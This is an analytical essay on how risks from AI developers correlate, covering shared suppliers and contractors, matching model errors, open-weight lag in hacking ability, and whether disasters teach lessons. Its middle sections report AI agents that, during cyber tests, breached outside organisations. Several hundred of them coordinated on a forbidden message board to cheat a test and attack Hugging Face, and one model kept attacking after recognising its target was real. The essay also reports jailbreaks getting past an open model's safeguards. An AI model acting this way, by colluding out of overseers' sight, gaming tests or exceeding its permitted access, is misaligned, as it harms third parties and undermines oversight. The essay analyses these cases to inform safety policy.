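Shared suppliers could make developers fail at the same time. Most developers train on Nvidia's chips, so a security hole in a widely used chip could expose several companies' models to theft at once. A breach at a cloud company or testing contractor that several developers use could do the same. Many developers also use Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models and datasets, and anyone who secretly altered a popular file there could affect every company that downloaded it.

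A developer can also build on another company's published model or train its own on that model's answers, and may then inherit flaws its staff don't know about. Staff who change employers, as Alexandr Wang did when he moved from Scale AI to Meta, bring habits and assumptions with them. But they can also pass on warnings, so fixes can spread this way as easily as mistakes.

The similarity of the models is the easiest of these links to measure, because researchers can give them all the same exam.

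### How often models make the same mistake

Two models that fail the same question may have failed for different reasons. If they also choose the same wrong answer, a shared cause is more likely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes every pair of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer.

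Suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and each question has four options. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about four questions and choose the same wrong option on one or two of those. The measure is then about 4%. If instead they are both wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong option on nine, the measure is 32%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards and on a résumé-scoring task. The models often agreed even when they were wrong. Two related Meta models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Anyone who counted companies would have treated the Google and Writer models as separate sources of error.

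More accurate models also shared more errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. If that still holds, frontier developers' models are the least likely to fail independently. But the study is from 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable than the ones it covered.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the 90.5% scored by the best model alone.

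The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on about one question in 60. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong together on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model were wrong half the time. The models may have failed together because some questions were much harder than the rest. A hard safety problem would likewise be a common cause of failure among developers.

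Models from competing companies can also be confidently wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again, so the matches were not coincidences between random guesses. The test was small, and one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. Faulty questions could also explain some of the agreement.

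Exam results are weak evidence about catastrophes, because two models that misread the same Colombian statute may behave quite differently when they have a chance to escape human control. The results are more directly relevant to how well AI can review the work of other AI, which developers increasingly use it to do. A company that asks a rival's model to check its own model's work may miss the errors that both models make.

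### Four developers, one summer of disclosures

In 2026 four developers disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, had entered other organisations' systems without permission. All the cases in the table happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, usually with some safeguards switched off.

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July after entering an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. A separate statement by OpenAI (2026) covers two further cases, in tests by the security firm Irregular and by the British government's AI Security Institute.

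OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January (CNA, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper reported in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

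| Developer | Date of incident | Outside organisations affected | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | Not disclosed | Irregular's test wrongly had internet access |
| Anthropic | From April | 3 | Irregular's test wrongly had internet access |
| Google | May | 3 | Irregular's test wrongly had internet access |
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face and at least one other | Agents tried to cheat on a test, kept going on tasks they could not solve and communicated without permission |
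| OpenAI | Not disclosed; Irregular reported it on 29 July | 1 | Irregular's test wrongly had internet access |
| OpenAI | Late July | Not stated | The British institute did not tell the agents how they could use the internet |
| Meta | Not disclosed; confirmed on 5 August | 1 | Irregular's test wrongly had internet access |

The third column can't be added up, because some organisations appear in it more than once. In one test, Irregular invented a company for the models to attack, but the name belonged to a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several developers attacked that site.

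Irregular also says the problem came from a single test scenario and that the developers' disclosures are not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular has an interest in making several incidents look like one, while Anthropic has some interest in emphasising its contractor's part. Both companies agree that the internet connection should not have been open.

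### A contractor as a common cause

The table shows four leading developers each having an incident within a few months, but these may not have been separate failures. Irregular ran the tests in five of the seven rows, and all four developers had at least one incident in those five rows. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of such an incident in a year, all four would have one in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. If one contractor had a 10% chance each year of making a mistake that affected all four, it would happen about once in ten years.

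The companies' own accounts make the shared contractor a better explanation for the four incidents than independent failures. The number of incidents alone would not show a shared cause, because if each developer had an independent 80% chance of an incident each year, all four would have one in 41% of years.

The timing of the disclosures can also make the failures look closer together than they were. The incidents with known dates are spread from January to July, but the companies disclosed or confirmed them between 21 July and 18 September because people started looking at about the same time. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had reported one, and Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

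An open connection alone rarely led to an incident. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The models also had to mistake a real system for part of the exercise, and models from different companies did so. Irregular adds that most frontier models could easily break into the site. The developers thus shared a contractor's error, and their models had similar skills and similar trouble recognizing a real system.

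The models differed more in what they did next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs, even after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Google says that Gemini also stopped in each case before doing further damage, although it had already entered the systems. Anthropic cautions that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that developers who share a fault need not suffer equally from it if some train their models to stop sooner.

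One advantage of a common cause is that a single repair can protect everyone. After the disclosures, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). If four developers had made unrelated mistakes, each would have had to find and fix its own.

The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals both call for outside testing, but if all the companies hired the same tester, they could all miss the same dangers. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor, which makes audits harder to compare but allows for auditors who make different mistakes. Companies could agree on one standard and use at least two testers with separate staff and systems, which would make audits somewhat easier to compare while still reducing the risk of shared mistakes.

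One developer's failure can also contribute to another's without any common cause. During the British institute's test, an agent from another company left a login credential where anyone could find it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then used it. The institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits, two involving OpenAI's model and the rest involving the other company's. Reusing the credential caused no serious harm. But in a more serious case, data or tools stolen during one escape could make the next one easier, so the risk from each developer would rise with the number of others that had already failed.

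### What the record leaves out

The companies have reported these incidents unevenly. Google told reporters that it had not needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and the company said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it, according to CNA. The Record noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents occurred. A developer missing from the table may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or not disclosed them.

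A developer that looks for incidents may still miss some. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), a Japanese report, reports that Anthropic used an AI-based search to collect the records for its first review and that the search missed many of them. The company blamed the pressure to publish quickly and admitted that it had trusted Claude too much. A developer that uses its own model to investigate that model's failures creates another common cause, because the same weakness could both produce an incident and hide it.

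The known harm was also far below a catastrophe. In what Anthropic considers its most serious case, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. A mistake in setting up a test is weak evidence about the causes of a much larger disaster, such as a model deliberately resisting every attempt to shut it down. The incidents better support the claim that developers share weaknesses than the claim that all their worst failures would have the same cause.

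### Counting copies instead of companies

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, so counting companies may miss most of the growth in risk. In its first review, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, had reached outside organisations. If each run independently carried that risk, a company would have a 35% chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs and a nearly 99% chance in 100,000.

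On these assumptions, 20,000 runs cause the same expected number of incidents whether one company does them all or two companies do half each. Another company raises the risk only by adding runs, and an existing company can add just as many by buying more computers.

The rate is very uncertain. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved attacks on the same organisation in the same scenario, so they were not independent. The rate depends even more on which records are counted. Anthropic's first review found one incident per 47,000 runs. It later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no new incident as serious as the four it already knew about, which gives one per 120 million records. Many of those records may have offered no opportunity to reach the internet, and other developers have not published comparable totals.

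OpenAI's July incident shows how copies can also influence one another. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

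That is nearly 60% of the agents in contact through the message board, but only a few per cent of all those launched. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined in. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test. Together, the agents also did things that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time.

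The risks from these 700 agents were therefore far from independent, because the agents ran on only a few models and many had the same problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

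Suppose that one agent in 20,000 would start such a group on its own, and that most of the agents it reached would follow. A company with 200 agents would have a 1% chance of starting one. With 20,000 agents, the chance would be 63%, and the group could also grow a hundred times as large. More copies would raise both the probability of an incident and its size, even if the number of companies stayed the same.

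Companies still matter, because their staff decide how many copies to run and whether the copies can communicate. In the formula *np*, a company remains one of the *n* developers, but its *p* depends on how many agents it runs and how it runs them. If one company ran ten times as many agents, that could add more danger than a new company running only a few. Every copy of a published model has the same built-in flaws unless its user has changed it. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in its July incident.

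### Similar technology and early release

Similarity between developers may also affect how long they wait before releasing a model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model companies that choose when to deploy an AI system that might be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can lead them to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more similar.

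One possible reason is that when companies use identical technology, waiting has a smaller reward, while the advantage of going first remains. Suppose two companies each have an even chance that their technology is safe. If the outcomes are independent, a company that waits has a one in four chance of being the only one with a safe product. If the technologies are identical, it has no chance of this, because its product is safe only when its rival's is too.

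Choi and colleagues also find an opposing incentive. A company may hold back to learn from a rival's experiment without bearing the risk, so too few companies may enter the market. The rival's experience should be more informative if the two companies use similar technology. But waiting protects a company only if it would survive a bad result, and it would not survive a terminal catastrophe.

If similarity makes companies release too early, it could cancel the benefit of having fewer independent risks. In the earlier example of ten developers, sharing half the risk lowered the chance of at least one failure from 40.1% to 24.8%. If earlier releases then raised each developer's yearly risk from 5% to about 8.7%, that chance would return to 40%, and the expected number of failures would rise from 0.5 to almost 0.9 a year.

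## Can one developer's failure be contained?

When a company releases a dangerous model too early, others may still be able to limit the damage. The number of actors affects how well they can do this, as well as the chance of a failure. A larger group is more likely to include someone who can find a remedy, but more people then have to apply it.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that a group's safety depends on how its members' efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up, so that a large contribution makes up for a small one. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land. This is a weakest-link problem, because the island floods if water gets over the lowest stretch. When several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile,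 only the most accurate shot matters, so this is a best-shot problem.

Adding members to a group makes it harder to solve weakest-link problems, where every member must succeed, and easier to solve best-shot problems, where one success is enough. If each member has a 90% chance of success, a group of two solves a weakest-link problem 81% of the time and a group of ten 35% of the time. If each member has a 30% chance, a group of two solves a best-shot problem 51% of the time and a group of ten 97% of the time.

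Preventing a terminal AI accident is a weakest-link problem because one careless developer is enough to cause one. Preventing an AI-assisted pandemic is also a weakest-link problem, since a single attacker could start one. Most cyberattacks are smaller, and their total harm is the sum of the damage from each attack.

Finding a remedy is a best-shot problem for all three, because everyone can copy a working vaccine, a software fix or a reliable method of controlling AI, whoever finds it. Hirshleifer showed that people are especially likely to neglect best-shot problems, because each person can leave the work to somebody else. An AI company may hope that a rival will pay for the safety research.

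The three harms differ more in how widely people must apply the remedy. Each vaccinated person slows an epidemic a little, so even partial vaccination helps, although eradicating a disease requires success in every country. An organisation that fixes 99% of its computers may still let an attacker in through one of the rest. An AI that had escaped and copied itself could be even harder to contain, if any surviving copy could spread again.

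### Many defenders against a few attackers

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), a letter defending Meta's decision to publish model weights, Mark Zuckerberg said he preferred a world where AI is widely deployed "so that larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". He wrote that Meta already does this on its social networks, where its AI catches the cruder systems that less sophisticated attackers use. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep their advantage because they have more computing power.

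Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more cautious. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he wants people to speed up the technologies that help defenders, rather than assume that defenders will win. His examples include air filtration, better vaccines and software that engineers can prove free of certain faults. He calls the programme "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for "defense, decentralization, democracy and differential". In a 2025 sequel he suggested building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, so he evidently doubts that defensive technology will always be enough.

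The July attack on Hugging Face is a good example for this side. The company used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A technology executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* says it did so because it couldn't get access to a capable enough frontier model. Restrictions meant to keep dangerous tools from attackers had apparently also kept them from the victim. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes the same argument for smaller security teams and volunteer programmers.

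Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom thinks some technologies could defeat any number of well-meaning defenders. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

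A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which individuals can't make. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people, and cities could not survive however many others wanted to protect them.

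Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and at cooperation between states. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He does not claim that a technology this dangerous exists today. His suggested safeguards include near-total surveillance, which would worsen the danger of concentrated power.

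The two sides disagree less once they specify how much harm a single successful attack would do. If defences stop 99.9% of attempts, a million fraudulent emails would lead to a thousand successful frauds, which is costly but tolerable. With the same defences, a thousand attempts to start a pandemic would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The speed of the response matters too. An engineer can write a software fix in hours and send it round the world. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain didn't authorise the first fully tested vaccine until December, by which time well over a million people had died. Zuckerberg's argument therefore applies to spam, fraud and most hacking, while Bostrom's applies to engineered pandemics. Buterin's air filters could narrow this difference in response time, since they work against new diseases,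 but people would have to install them in advance.

### How far open models lag behind

If defenders need time, it matters a great deal how quickly dangerous abilities spread from the leading developers to everyone else. Epoch AI has measured how quickly AI abilities in general spread. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

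The size of the gap depends heavily on the word "significantly". Capability scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an online essay, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

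*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It puts leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

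The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations, which had no human defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

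Neither model had to match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 on turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights were due at the end of August, came closer. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives a longer lag for another Chinese model's overall ability.

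| Who measured it, and how | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability, as reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

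On some tasks there may be hardly any lag. In November the firm A Security tested how well seven models could find flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models found per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It scored only 33 on the Intelligence Index, about half the leader's score. A Security did not test any Anthropic model, and it ran all seven models inside its own attack software, which may have narrowed the differences.

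Another firm, Vals, compared a restricted OpenAI model with a DeepSeek model in simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report, says that OpenAI's model met 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%. In the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could partly make up the difference by trying more often.

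### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a company that publishes the model's weights permanently loses these options, because users can keep and share copies on private, unmonitored machines.

Z.ai did take some precautions. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of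 Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from earlier open models.

For open weights, then, containment has to come from protecting the possible targets, and the lag is the time available for doing it.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Anthropic tried to use that time in April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

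Mediafax reproduces a social media post summarising a study of 13 large American companies in the programme. The companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than before, relative to 267 Chinese technology companies that Anthropic had excluded. The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so some of the difference may reflect which companies it picked.

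These results show the best-shot part of the defence working well. Getting the fixes onto everyone's computers takes longer, and the programmer jyn calls it "the hard remaining part" in *a year to fix security*.

Suppose users install fixes at a rate that halves the number of unprotected computers every two months. After four months a quarter are still unprotected, and after seven months about 9%. If each halving takes six months, as it might for hospital equipment, 63% are unprotected after four months and 45% after seven. Even at the faster rate, Z.ai's two-week delay would reduce the number by only 16%. The leading developers keep improving their models, so the next set of flaws may turn up before users have installed fixes for the last.

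Fixes can help attackers too. Firefox's developers publish code changes before users receive the update, and anyone who reads a change can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks. They succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Attackers were already exploiting new disclosures quickly without this model. Digital Today describes two flaws that attackers used within 20 hours and 10 hours of disclosure. A defender with a six-month lead in finding flaws may therefore have less than a day between announcing one and facing an attack.

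The leaders can also lose some of their head start by slowing down alone. If they are six months ahead and stop for three months while open developers continue, the next dangerous ability may reach the public only three months after it reaches the leaders, which would give defenders half as long to prepare. The loss would be smaller if open developers depend on learning from the leaders' models, because they would then slow down too. If someone stole a leader's weights, the head start could disappear entirely.

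### The first months after GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights tested the predictions of disaster. In early October 2026, more than a month later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. Later in October, programmers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of a "Black October", and reports of hacking increased.

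In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it. Emergency security teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working, and public infrastructure had not collapsed. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, could steal a user's files only if the user visited a website that the attacker had prepared.

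The episode supports Zuckerberg and Buterin on cyberattacks, at least over two months. It is much weaker evidence about how an open release in April would have gone. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and many of the flaws it could find were already known. The episode is also weak evidence about pandemics, because even with a long head start, nobody can send a fix to billions of people overnight.

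### Whether smaller disasters serve as warnings

If more developers cause more recoverable disasters, the world might learn from those disasters how to prevent a terminal catastrophe, or it might become less able to cope with the next failure. A simple calculation shows how much the risk of a terminal catastrophe depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose one recoverable disaster happens each year, the risk of a terminal catastrophe is 1% in the first year, and each disaster changes the following year's terminal risk by a fixed proportion. With twice as many developers, two disasters happen each year and the starting risk is 2%. The table shows the total terminal risk over ten years, using invented figures.

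| Effect of each disaster on the yearly terminal risk | One disaster a year | Two disasters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a fifth | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| None | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| Raises it by a fifth | 23% | 88% |

When people learn from disasters, doubling the number of developers raises the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, because the lessons also come twice as fast. But the same doubling nearly quadruples the risk if disasters weaken the world's defences.

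Nuclear history offers some evidence that states learn from failures. Klyman and Piliero describe the rules on nuclear weapons as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that rules on AI will not require a similar catastrophe. But states did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, when five countries already had the bomb. They acted faster after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon went off. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications line and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Yet a mistake from the crisis happened again in 1979, when test data appeared on warning screens and caused a false alarm.

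Civil nuclear power has a better example. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no known deaths, yet before the end of the year American power companies had founded a body to inspect one another's plants. The AI incidents of summer 2026 also led to pauses in training and the White House Accord within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. These measures did not prevent another OpenAI model from bypassing its safeguards in September.

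A disaster can also provoke a response that adds to the danger. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. By then the US government had responded to the attack by greatly expanding biodefence research, which increased the number of people with access to dangerous germs.

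A disaster can give a society a defensive technology and also make it less willing to use that technology. Scientists learned during the Covid-19 pandemic how to develop a vaccine in under a year, but the pandemic also left many people distrustful of vaccines and health officials. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the technology behind the fastest Covid vaccines.

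In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin calls scenarios in which lesser harms leave civilisation more fragile "Decay". In one, a computer virus aimed at one country's banks spreads to hospitals, commerce and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Martin's intuition is that decay is quite plausible but less likely than war to end in an existential catastrophe, except where it spreads powerful weapons.

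People may also learn the wrong lesson from small disasters. Companies learn from a wave of hacking to install security fixes faster, but that would not help them notice a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. Such a model might not cause any smaller disasters first.

Even a relevant lesson has to reach everyone who could cause the same disaster. In 1975, an accident at a Soviet reactor near Leningrad exposed faults in its design. The authorities kept the details from the operators of similar reactors, including those at Chernobyl, where one exploded in 1986. When any one AI developer can cause a terminal catastrophe, learning from accidents is also a weakest-link problem, and competing companies in different countries have more reasons to keep their failures secret than the operators of a single state's power stations.
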